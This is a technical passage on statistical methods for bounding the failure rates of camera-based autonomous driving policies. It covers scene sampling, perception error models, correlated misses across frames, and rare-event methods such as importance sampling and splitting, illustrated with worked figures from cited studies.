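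The number of cities sampled can matter as much as the number of drives. Poh and colleagues trained two camera-based driving models without data from Pittsburgh and tested them on NAVSIM, a benchmark that evaluates planned paths on recorded scenes. The models' driving scores fell by about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and by less than one point in the other cities. NAVSIM covers four cities. If an assessor treated these as a random sample of the world's cities, finding no failures in any of them would only put the failure probability below 53%. The practical solution is to certify the policy for those four cities only. The assessor then has to fix each city's share of the driving and sample drives within each city accordingly.

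### Input uncertainty and the bootstrap

Researchers who simulate queues and factories have long studied the same problem under the name input uncertainty. In *Revisiting Direct Bootstrap Resampling for Input Model Uncertainty*, Barton, Lam and Song (2018) divide simulation error into extrinsic error, which arises because a finite data sample stands in for the true input distribution, and intrinsic error, which arises because the number of runs is finite. They cite a study of queues with 500 observations in which nominal 90% confidence intervals that ignored extrinsic error contained the true waiting time at most 20% of the time.

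Their remedy is the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the old. An assessor with 2,000 scenes would draw 2,000 from them with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and calculate the failure rate. Repeating this many times shows how much the failure rate depends on which scenes are in the sample. In a queue simulation, each resample requires new runs, and the noise in those runs makes the interval too wide. Barton and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the resampled results towards their mean. Lam and Qian, in *Subsampling to Enhance Efficiency in Input Uncertainty Quantification*, propose subsampling to make the two layers of sampling more efficient. With complete driving scenes, the assessor can reuse each scene's stored result instead of running new simulations.

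The bootstrap breaks down when no scene fails. Every resampled failure rate is then zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) describes the same problem for weather events that never occur in a set of simulations. The bootstrap is still too optimistic if one of the 2,000 scenes fails in its single run. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is then 0.0015, compared with 0.0024 for Clopper-Pearson.

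Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, explain when recorded data are a poor substitute for the true distribution. They consider the probability that a sum of many random quantities exceeds a high level. If extreme values of the individual quantities are very unlikely, the sum usually exceeds the level because many quantities are slightly above average, and recorded data can represent this well. If extreme values are more common, the sum usually exceeds the level because of a single huge value. A sample without such a value misses almost all of the probability, and the bootstrap greatly understates the uncertainty, even when the number of observations approaches the inverse of the probability being estimated. Statistical extrapolation of the extremes helped somewhat but introduced other errors.

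A crash may result from a combination of moderate rain, a slightly late reaction and a fairly short gap, each of which occurs separately in the recordings. It may also result from an object that no car has ever recorded. Recombining recorded conditions can reproduce the first kind of crash but not the second.

### Perturbed and generated scenes

A developer who has too few scenes can alter existing ones. Ljungbergh and colleagues insert a vehicle on a collision course and randomly vary its position, orientation and speed. They estimate that each recording can yield hundreds of unique scenarios, and they run each scenario 100 times. But the scenarios come from only 14 hand-picked recordings, and the renderer can only move rigid objects, so no scenario tests a possible collision with a pedestrian. The researchers describe good performance on their benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for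 good driving.

Statistically, the variants of one recording form a cluster. With 500 variants of each of 2,000 scenes, the assessor has a million runs but only 2,000 independent observations. An experiment with programming agents shows how much results can depend on the original. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code in 54 repair tasks without changing what it does, using 20 random variants per task. The rewriting harmed the agents' performance mainly on a small set of tasks and left others unaffected. Testing 20 variants of a single unaffected task would not have revealed the problem.

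The variants also change the sampling distribution. Even if the assessor tests only one variant of each newly drawn scene, the binomial limit applies to altered scenes, which may be more or less dangerous than real ones. A failure in a realistic variant is a genuine finding, but the assessor still has to determine how often that situation occurs. Variants without failures lower the limit for real scenes only under an additional assumption, for instance that the alterations would have reproduced any common hazard missing from the recordings.

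Generative models can produce an unlimited number of scenes. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents one that can generate plausible camera images after the car has left the recorded path. A million runs without a failure, each from a newly generated scene, would put the failure probability below 3 in a million for the generator's own distribution. But a generator trained only on the 2,000 scenes adds no data about the population. If those scenes contain no unusual trailer, only the generator's extrapolation determines whether and how often it produces one. A generator trained on many other drives adds information, but nobody knows how many independent scenes that information is equivalent to.

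In NVIDIA's tests, the generator preserved the ranking of the policies, which supports using it to compare them. But a simulator that halved every failure rate would also preserve the ranking, and it would make a policy with a true failure probability of 0.0018 appear to meet the limit of 0.001.

### Overlap with the training data

A policy may do better on the test scenes than on the population because its training data included the same places. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the data again into separate geographic areas, which reduced this share to 0.2%, and trained each model once on each division. They compared the two resulting versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that were in neither version's training data, although the training data from the original division usually included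 the same places.

The three models with cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new division, while a model without sensors lost only 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive, one of the camera-based models, scored zero on 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%. Its overall score differed by 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed in the same direction, but by only 0.7 points elsewhere. The models trained on the original division also predicted roads that no camera could see. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) had already identified such leakage in datasets for networks that draw maps from camera images, and also proposed geographic divisions.

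Overlap between training and test locations does not invalidate the binomial calculation, but it changes the population the result applies to. If a robotaxi will operate only on streets where it was trained, new recordings from those streets are the right test. If it will also drive elsewhere, the test should include unfamiliar places in the same proportion as the intended use, so the developer has to keep whole areas out of the training data.

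The size of the effect in simulators that re-render scenes is unclear. Poh and colleagues, who used recorded scenes, report that an earlier study with partly re-rendered scenes found no loss when a model had not seen the test city. Gao and colleagues checked for an effect on another simulator benchmark, where 68 of the 100 routes shared recordings with their training data. Compared with other models, their policy scored 1.4 points better on these routes, but the margin of error was about 13 points, so the test could not rule out a substantial advantage.

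## Can a statistical model of perception errors stand in for the camera and the network?

A test on recorded scenes runs the real network on every image, which is slow and limits the assessor to the available scenes. A perception error model replaces both the camera and the network with a table or function that gives, for each true state of the surroundings, the probability of every estimate the network might output. The rest of the system is often simple enough for exhaustive model checking, so the assessor regains the formal model that a camera-driven policy lacks. But the result depends on assumptions that counting failures over complete runs does not require. The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent from frame to frame.

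### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

To build such a model, an engineer first divides the true states into cells, such as ranges of distance to an obstacle. The engineer then runs the network on labelled images from each cell and counts how often it outputs each value. These counts form a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by the number of images from that cell gives the probability of each output in that cell. Adding the control policy and the laws of motion produces a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A model checker can then calculate how likely the chain is to reach a failure.

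*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The researchers divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of them. TaxiNet's heading estimate was "straight" for 4,748 of these, "left" for 2,139 and "right" for 148, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

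| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

A similar table covers the distance from the line, and the model treats the errors in distance and heading as independent. With these tables and a simple controller, an aircraft that is on the line and heading straight continues straight with probability 0.61, turns left with probability 0.12 and turns right with probability 0.27.

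Boeing's safety requirements were that the aircraft stay within 8 metres of the centre line and that its heading stay within 35 degrees of the line. Solving the published chain gives a 0.9% chance of violating the distance limit within three control steps and a 1.7% chance of violating the heading limit. Within 29 steps, the chances rise to about 21% and 26%. These figures are for an experimental network in a very coarse model of an aircraft, but they show how quickly frequent small errors can add up. Each calculation takes the model checker less than a tenth of a second.

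The researchers also added a guard that rejects an image when certain patterns of neuron activity suggest an error. About 82% of the images passed. On those, TaxiNet recognised a straight heading with probability 0.727, compared with 0.675 without the guard, and the computed failure probabilities fell.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of inputs "remains fixed over time" and that the test images are representative, meaning "independently drawn samples from this fixed underlying distribution". Consecutive video frames are not independent, so they violate the second assumption. The finite-scene problem also applies to images as much as to runs.

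### Intervals instead of single probabilities

The probabilities in the table are estimates from a finite number of images. This hardly matters for the 0.675 entry, whose 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.664 to 0.686. The zero is more troublesome because, although TaxiNet never reported "right" for an aircraft heading left, the one-sided 95% upper limit for this error with 2,101 images is 0.14%.

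The researchers used a program called FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for each failure probability, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The intervals were narrower with the guard than without it. FACT could handle only three control steps within the two-hour limit, and only after the researchers had removed every transition that never occurred in the data. Removing these transitions made very little difference to the results for one property over two steps. That is reassuring for failure probabilities of 1% or more, but an assessor who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 cannot ignore errors that may occur in 1.4 of 1,000 images.

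An interval Markov decision process represents this uncertainty by replacing each entry of the table with a range. The model checker then finds the highest failure probability that any values within those ranges can produce.

The checker works backwards from the end of the run. Suppose the network can locate an obstacle correctly, misplace it or miss it, and the car will then crash with probability 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.02 respectively. The intervals for the three reports are 0.90 to 0.96, 0.03 to 0.08, and 0.005 to 0.02. The checker first gives each report its lowest probability, which uses up 0.935. It assigns the remaining 0.065 to the most dangerous reports first: 0.015 to a miss, which reaches its upper limit, and 0.05 to a misplaced obstacle. The worst-case crash probability is

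0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.08 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00057.

Assigning the remainder to the safest reports first gives a best case of 0.00023. The checker repeats this calculation for every state and time step.

The worst case is a valid bound only if every interval contains its true value. As with the 20 checkpoints, the assessor therefore has to divide the permitted error of 5%, which leaves 0.05% for each of 100 cells. Showing that the miss rate in one cell is below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 7,600 independent images without a miss, instead of 2,995, and all 100 cells need about 760,000. However, the assessor can reuse the table after a change to the control policy, while a direct test needs new runs.

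### Conservative models for emergency braking

Besides sampling error, cells introduce error because the detection probability varies within them. A network usually detects an obstacle more easily at the near edge of a cell's distance range than at the far edge, so an interval for the cell's average probability may not contain the probability at either edge. Cleaveland and colleagues correct for this by fitting a logistic curve to the detection probability across all distances. They then widen each cell's Clopper-Pearson interval, above and below, by the amount the curve changes within the cell. Narrow cells need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their intervals are wider before the correction. The proof assumes that the curve changes at least as much within each cell as the true probability does. The researchers say this largely held in their experiments, but they leave a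 theoretical analysis to future work.

They tested the method in the simulator CARLA on a car that has to brake for a stationary vehicle, using the object detector YOLO11. For the table, they drove towards the vehicle 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second and collected about 181,000 labelled frames. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability.

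For every cell width tested, the range from the full method contained this whole interval. A model with single probabilities instead of confidence intervals never contained the true value, and a model without the widening was valid only for narrow cells. This is good evidence that both corrections are necessary. But a crash rate of two in three is easy to measure, and agreement at that rate is only weak evidence that the method works for a policy that crashes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, where the outcome may depend on unusual sequences of errors.

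The intervals also treat all frames as independent, although each drive contributed about 362 of them. A cell 5 metres wide contains roughly 4,300 frames from 500 drives. If the detector tends to either detect or miss the vehicle throughout those 5 metres, the cell contains only about 500 independent observations, and its confidence interval should be about three times as wide.

### A guarantee for a new environment

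Every table describes the environment its images came from. Peper and colleagues examine what happens to the safety bound when the system moves to a different environment, and their answer combines two kinds of probability.

The first step is to build an interval model from data collected in the original environment and compute s, the lowest probability of a safe run. At this stage, s is an ordinary frequentist bound with 95% confidence.

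They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the error probabilities there lie within the model's intervals. For each cell, they start with a prior that treats all error distributions as equally plausible and update it with the new counts. They draw many random distributions from the updated prior and calculate the share that fits inside the intervals. If the whole model fits with probability v, then with probability v the system is safe in at least a share s of runs in the new environment. This statement does not depend on the original 95%, because the bound applies to any system whose error probabilities lie inside the intervals, however the intervals were chosen. However, v is a degree of belief and depends on the prior, especially when some cells have little data.

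The first test used a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint despite noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The verified lower bound on its probability of success ranged from 69% to 84% across ten starting positions. The researchers then compared the original environment with ten others that added a systematic bias to the position estimates. In the original environment, the agent succeeded in every test run and v was between 0.65 and 0.78. In the biased environments, the success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%, and v was always 0. The method recognised large changes reliably. The researchers excluded smaller changes because they could not tell whether the system still belonged inside the model, so the test does not cover the cases an assessor would find hardest.

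The algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates within a cell but not among the cells, which is weaker than the theorems require. With 576 cells and a 5% error limit for each, up to 29 cells on average could contain a wrong interval, so the model as a whole does not have 95% confidence. Dividing the error by 576 as well would fix this but widen the intervals.

The values of v are also medians over the cells, but the theorem needs the probability that all cells fit at once. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The median works well for detecting a changed environment, but it cannot serve as v in the guarantee. If the new data covered only 100 cells and the median were 0.78, at least 50 cells would each have a probability of 0.78 or less. The calculation treats the cells as independent, so the probability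 that all of them fit would be at most 0.78^50, or about 4 in a million.

The size of the cells can affect the verified probability of success more than the system does. In a comparison with the waypoint agent, halving the cell width raised that probability from 3.6% to 99.98%, because a model with large cells includes movements that cannot occur. In a second test, a simulated car had to climb a hill while a network estimated its position from images. The verified probability of reaching the top was 99.91% from two starting states, which would just meet a limit of 1 failure in 1,000. But in both states the car started close to the top and at or near its highest speed.

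### Errors that last for several frames

All the models so far draw the error at each time step independently of earlier errors. Suppose a network misses the car ahead in 1% of frames. If misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in ten given consecutive frames is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If each miss continues into the next frame with probability 0.9, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9^9, or about 0.4%. If the network detects the car in either all ten frames or none, the probability is 1%.

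A confusion matrix shows the same 1% in all three cases. The differences carry over to a complete run of 60 seconds with ten frames per second:

| Dependence between frames | Ten given frames all missed | At least one ten-frame miss in 600 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10^20 | about 6 in 10^18 |
| Each miss persists with probability 0.9 | 0.4% | about 21% |
| All frames alike | 1% | 1% |
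| Any dependence at all | at most 1% | at most 60% |

Assuming complete dependence is therefore not safe for a whole run. With a persistence of 0.9, misses are long enough to be dangerous and still frequent enough to occur in many runs. The limit of 60% follows from the miss rate alone. A run of 600 frames contains six misses on average, and every run with a ten-frame miss contains at least ten, so at most six in ten runs can include one. To keep ten-frame misses below 1 in 1,000 runs without assuming anything about dependence, an assessor would need a miss rate below 1 in 60,000 frames.

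Interval models do not solve this problem, because their intervals account for sampling error in the average miss rate but not for a higher miss rate after a miss. If the interval for a 1% miss rate extends to 3%, the highest probability the model allows for ten misses in a row is 0.03^10, which is still less than 1 in 10^15.

Perception errors probably persist from one image to the next. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same image. Its errors are systematic and look random only because the images vary. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so consecutive images of a distant vehicle are nearly identical.

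Pai nevertheless assumes that images are independent when deriving requirements for an aircraft system that has to recognise "No Entry" signs. The system judges each sign from 12 images, and its probability of failing to recognise the sign must be at most 0.0002. If one detection in 12 were enough and the images were independent, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images, since 0.49^12 is about 0.0002. With complete dependence, it could miss the sign in only 0.02% of images. Requiring several detections would change the 49% figure, but the permitted miss rate would still depend on the independence assumption.

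The same assumption of independence may make TaxiNet's guard look better than it is. After a rejected image, the system takes another, up to ten times. If 17.9% of images fail the check independently, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if glare on the taxiway caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too. TaxiNet's heading errors could persist in the same way. The network outputs "left" with probability 0.304 when the aircraft is heading straight and 0.107 when it is heading right. An aircraft heading straight could therefore be misread as heading left, turn right, and be misread as heading left again. The probability of both errors is 3.3% if they are independent but up to 10.7% if they share a cause.

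### How long a miss has to last

Even short misses can be dangerous. In highway tests described in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, which is four frames at ten frames per second. The car crashed in 27.3% of runs because the controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

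Many systems also use a tracker, software that remembers objects across frames and can bridge short gaps in detection. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With a miss rate of 1%, fourteen misses in a row have a probability of 10^-28 if they are independent. With a persistence of 0.9, meaning that each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.25%, which exceeds the assessor's limit of 0.1% for a whole run.

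Trackers also often assume that a detector's misses are independent from one time step to the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call this unrealistic because detections at nearby time steps are highly correlated. They show a recorded drive in which a laser-based detector loses a distant black car for three time steps. A tracker that assumes an independent 5% chance of a miss at each step would lower its confidence that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. A tracker that allows for persistent misses would lower it only to 87.5%.

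Their own tracker gives each object a hidden state, detectable or not, that changes over time as a Markov chain. This improved a standard tracking score by 1.3 points with a simple detector but only 0.2 points with a strong one, perhaps because the tracker already accounted for objects hidden behind others. The small gain is weak evidence about safety, since the score counts all errors equally and long misses are a small share of them.

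### Error models with a memory

The simplest remedy is to make the miss probability depend on the previous result as well as the true state, so that the table has one miss probability after a detection and another after a miss. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations with such a two-state chain, in which the user sets the overall miss rate and an average miss length of up to 10 seconds.

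Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, estimated the chain from data instead. They ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the 1,000 recorded scenes of the nuScenes dataset. They divided the surroundings into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide and distinguished four levels of visibility. For each combination of zone and visibility, they estimated how likely a detected object is to stay detected and a missed one to stay missed. For zones with little data, they also used information from neighbouring zones.

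They then simulated three sensor setups in three traffic scenarios, with 500 runs for each combination. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car with only a camera came within 1 metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, and the cars with lidar never did. The camera setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but estimated the pedestrian's position incorrectly, so a model of missed detections alone would not have revealed the danger.

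The labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, so this chain cannot represent a miss of 0.4 seconds. It also draws a new position error at every step, although a network that gets a distance wrong in one frame will probably get it wrong in the next too. Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if it makes the car behave as it would with the real sensors and network. They note that checking this properly for a model fitted to real data requires physical tests.

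A two-state chain can still badly underestimate the probability of long misses, because in the chain a miss is equally likely to end however long it has lasted. Suppose half of all missed frames come from objects that the network never recognises, and the other half from misses that persist with probability 0.8. The average persistence is 0.9, as before. The probability of missing an object in 50 given consecutive frames, or five seconds, is then 0.5%, but the two-state chain gives 0.006%. Piazzoni and colleagues list several more flexible models that use recurrent neural networks or hidden states to reproduce errors over time, most of them fitted to private data.

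Other work uses the dependence directly. A dangerous area that is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next, and the safety bound for mobile robots in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) allows for this. The monitor in *TRIM* (2026) searches the network's internal activity over several frames for signs of a current or approaching miss.

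A model with memory needs far more data than the number of frames suggests. If a network misses 1% of frames and an average miss lasts ten frames, a dataset the size of TaxiNet's contains only about 11 separate misses. A 95% interval for the probability that a miss continues into the next frame then runs from about 0.83 to 0.95. Across that interval, the probability of missing 50 given consecutive frames ranges from 1 in a million to 8 in 10,000, even if the two-state chain is correct. Complete runs with the real network do not require this estimate, because each run counts as one observation however strongly its frames depend on one another.

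## Can rare failures be bounded with fewer simulated runs?

Estimating a small failure probability takes many runs because almost all of them end without a failure. If a policy fails with probability p, an estimate from n runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(n × p). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p runs. That is 100,000 runs for a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs and 100 million for one that fails once in a million. At 60 seconds per run, 100 million runs amount to about 190 years of driving. Even showing that p is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

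Importance sampling and splitting make dangerous runs more common, then correct the estimate to account for this. They can estimate the probability of a known kind of failure with thousands of times fewer runs than plain sampling. But without assumptions about where failures occur, neither method reduces the number of runs needed to rule out an unknown kind of failure.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in 1 of 10,000 runs under the target distribution, the one the assessor wants to know about. The policy hits the pedestrian in 1 of 100 such runs and never crashes otherwise, so p is 1 in a million. The assessor can instead make the pedestrian step out in half of the simulated runs. This is 5,000 times as often as under the target, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. After 20,000 runs, the assessor will have seen about 100 crashes,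 enough to estimate p with an error of 10%.

In general, let f(x) be the probability of inputs x under the target, g(x) their probability under the distribution the assessor draws from, called the proposal, and h(x) the chance that a run with these inputs fails. Each failed run receives the density ratio f(x)/g(x) as its weight, and the estimate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of all runs. Its expected value is

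Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × h(x)

= Σ f(x) × h(x) = p.

The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that g(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible under the target.

The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under the target. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) explains that every weight would then equal p and the estimate would be exact, but that constructing this proposal requires knowing p. The paper approximates the ideal proposal with the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous, adjusts the current proposal to make similar runs more likely, and repeats.

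### The need for a known density

The assessor needs a density only for the inputs whose frequency the proposal changes, because everything else cancels out of the ratio. In the example, the assessor only needs to know that the pedestrian steps out in 1 of 10,000 runs, and can treat the camera images and the network as a black box. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses "black box" in this sense, for a system whose logic is unknown but whose inputs have a known distribution that the tester can change.

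Such an input distribution is a partial formal model, and errors in it carry over to the result. If pedestrians really step out in 1 of 5,000 runs, the estimate will be half the true failure probability, however many runs the assessor adds.

An assessor who has only recorded images doesn't know their probabilities, and so can't calculate the ratio needed to correct for a generator that produces more dangerous ones. The assessor can still choose unequally among 2,000 recorded scenes, because each has a known probability of 1/2,000 in a uniform draw. Running a dangerous-looking scene ten times as often as a uniform draw would, and giving its failures a weight of 1/10, can speed up the estimate for those 2,000 scenes, but not for the population they came from.

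Long runs can also make the weights vary too much, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its random choices. If another driver makes a 50:50 choice at each of 600 time steps and the proposal changes the odds to 60:40, the weights still average 1, but their variance exceeds 40 billion. A practical proposal therefore has to keep the original probabilities for most choices.

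### Missed failure modes

An importance sampling estimate can be far too low and still look precise. Suppose the only random input is the error in the measured distance to the car ahead, and this error is normally distributed. If the policy overestimates the distance by more than 4.75 standard deviations, it hits that car, with a probability of 1 in a million. If it underestimates the distance by more than 4.26 standard deviations, it brakes so hard that the car behind hits it, with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The true failure probability is therefore 11 in a million.

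An assessor who has found only the first kind of crash might shift the centre of the normal distribution to 4.75. About half of all runs then end in a crash, and 10,000 runs give an estimate close to 1 in a million, with a 95% interval from about 0.95 to 1.05 in a million. The true value is 11 times higher. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, because the shifted distribution produces the second kind of crash about once in 10^19 runs. The estimate is still unbiased because such a crash, if it occurred, would have a weight of about 50 trillion.

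Arief and colleagues prove this for a general version of the example. The estimate settles near the probability of the failure mode that the proposal covers, and the usual measure of relative error stays small. Seeing many crashes does not rule out this error either. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, warns that an estimate can collapse in this way even when the proposal makes the rare event more frequent.

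### Guarantees for a finite number of runs

The Clopper-Pearson interval does not apply to weighted failures, because each run now contributes a weight instead of 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give a bound that does. They use a defensive mixture, which draws a share a of the runs from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the target itself. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − a). If M is the average weighted result of n runs, V its sample variance and delta the permitted error probability, then with probability at least 1 − delta

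p ≤ M + √(2 × V × ln(2/delta)/n) + 7 × W × ln(2/delta)/(3 × (n − 1)).

The proof requires correct densities and independent runs, and the assessor must fix the proposal and n before drawing the runs. The proof still holds if the proposal misses some failure modes.

In a test with a simulated quadrotor whose true failure probability was about 0.0137, a million runs using a learned failure region gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for a million plain runs. The region missed some failures, but the bound allows for this. The improvement is useful, though failures in this test were not rare, occurring in more than 1% of runs.

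The last term of the bound makes it hard to establish very small failure probabilities. With half the runs drawn from the target distribution and 95% confidence, it takes about 17,200 runs to bring this term alone below 0.001, whereas plain sampling needs 2,995 runs without a failure to establish a bound of 0.001. In the example with two kinds of crash, 10,000 runs from such a mixture would give a valid upper limit of about 0.0017, which is far too high to support a claim about 1 in a million.

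A better formula could not eliminate the need for extra runs. If an unknown failure mode lies outside the region the proposal favours, only the runs from the target can reveal it. When half the runs come from the target, excluding an unknown mode whose probability is 1 in 1,000 takes at least 5,990 clean runs, twice as many as with plain sampling.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a defensive mixture outside certification, to estimate the failure rate of a robot that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs to observe 100 failures.

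Arief and colleagues obtain a stronger result by assuming more. They train a classifier to enclose all failures and estimate the probability of that larger set, which can only overstate the risk. The number of runs required grows far more slowly than 1/p as the failure probability p shrinks. But the guarantee depends on orthogonal monotonicity, the assumption that if one situation causes a failure, every situation at least as extreme in all respects does too. This is plausible for a simple controller, where a shorter gap and a higher closing speed always make a crash more likely. It may not hold for a camera network, which could miss a truck at one sun angle and detect it at a lower, more extreme one.

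### Splitting

Splitting approaches a rare failure in stages. The assessor chooses a measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, and sets a series of thresholds that lead towards a crash. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the failure probability as a product:

p = P(threshold 1) × P(threshold 2, given threshold 1) × … × P(failure, given the last threshold)

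If each of six stages has a probability of 1 in 10, the failure probability is 1 in a million. If the runs within each stage were independent, about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, would be enough to estimate it with an error of 10%.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) uses a version that discards runs that fall short of the next threshold and replaces them with copies of runs that reach it. The program keeps each copy up to the moment the original run crossed the threshold, then simulates the rest again with new random numbers.

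This version needs no density, because the simulator draws every continuation from its own distribution. But the assessor must be able to save and restore the complete simulation state, including everything the policy remembers from earlier camera frames. Some randomness must also remain after the restart, because if the only random choice is which recorded scene to use, all copies of a run end the same way. Copies that end differently still share a scene, so they don't increase the number of independent scenes tested.

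In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) randomly change the conditions of the surviving runs, such as the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and simulate these runs again from the beginning instead of restarting them midway. The changes have to preserve the relative probabilities of the conditions, so this version does require a known distribution.

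They tested openpilot with simulated camera images on a stretch of highway in CARLA. Each run lasted at most 10 seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. About 1 in 10,000 runs failed, which they convert to one failure in 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to 10, and an importance sampler trained on the splitting results reduced it by a factor of about 100. But for events more common than 1 in 1,000, plain sampling was more efficient than splitting, so an assessor who only has to enforce the limit in the running example would gain little from splitting.

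Splitting can also miss failure modes. If a car drives normally for nine seconds and then swerves because its network misreads a lane marking, the first nine seconds show no sign of danger, and the program may discard similar runs early. Norden and colleagues note that the number of runs and the way the algorithm varies them limit which failure modes it finds. Innes and Ramamoorthy cite a guarantee that the estimate converges as the number of runs grows, but the guarantee doesn't limit the error for any particular number of runs.

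### Accelerated driving tests

O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to two learned policies, one based mainly on lidar and one that also used camera images. Each policy drove among five other vehicles on a simulated section of a Californian motorway. To model the other drivers, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate human driving in recorded traffic, then placed a normal distribution on 404 of the network weights. This gave them a probability density over traffic behaviour, which they could shift towards more dangerous driving.

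Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. For the lidar policy, the estimated probability of one such event was 0.00133 from 1.3 million plain runs and 0.00108 from 100,000 importance-sampling runs, the latter with a standard error of about 0.0001. The 95% interval for the importance-sampling estimate lies entirely below the plain-sampling estimate. This could be chance, since the researchers compared several events, but a partly missed failure mode would cause the same kind of error.

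The comparison also leaves out the runs used to find the proposal, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs for the lidar policy. For the rarest event reported, 600,000 plain runs would have given a standard error about half that of importance sampling. The search is easier to justify if testers can reuse the proposal. For the camera policy, whose simulations were about 15 times slower, the search took only 20,000 runs.

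Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced the number of simulated runs much further. In their method, the surrounding vehicles normally behave as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network raises the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre. Limiting the changes to those moments keeps the product of weights manageable. They trained the network only on moments that could lead to a crash, discarding more than 99% of the time steps.

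On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 6 million ordinary 400-metre runs, but in about 1 in 310 runs with the trained traffic. A 90% interval of ±30% around the estimate required 190 million ordinary runs, compared with about 91,000 runs using the new method. The new method's weighted crash rate agreed with the rate from 234 million ordinary runs, which is strong evidence for the method in that setting. A variant that trained on data from the traffic it was currently generating caused more and more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate.

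The researchers also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same relative precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million for plain sampling. These numbers apply to crashes caused by other vehicles' manoeuvres, and the probabilities of those manoeuvres came from driving data. The study did not vary the weather. A sensor fault that causes a crash in 1% of drives would be thousands of times as common as the crashes the researchers were measuring, but 156 tests would still have a 21% chance of missing it.

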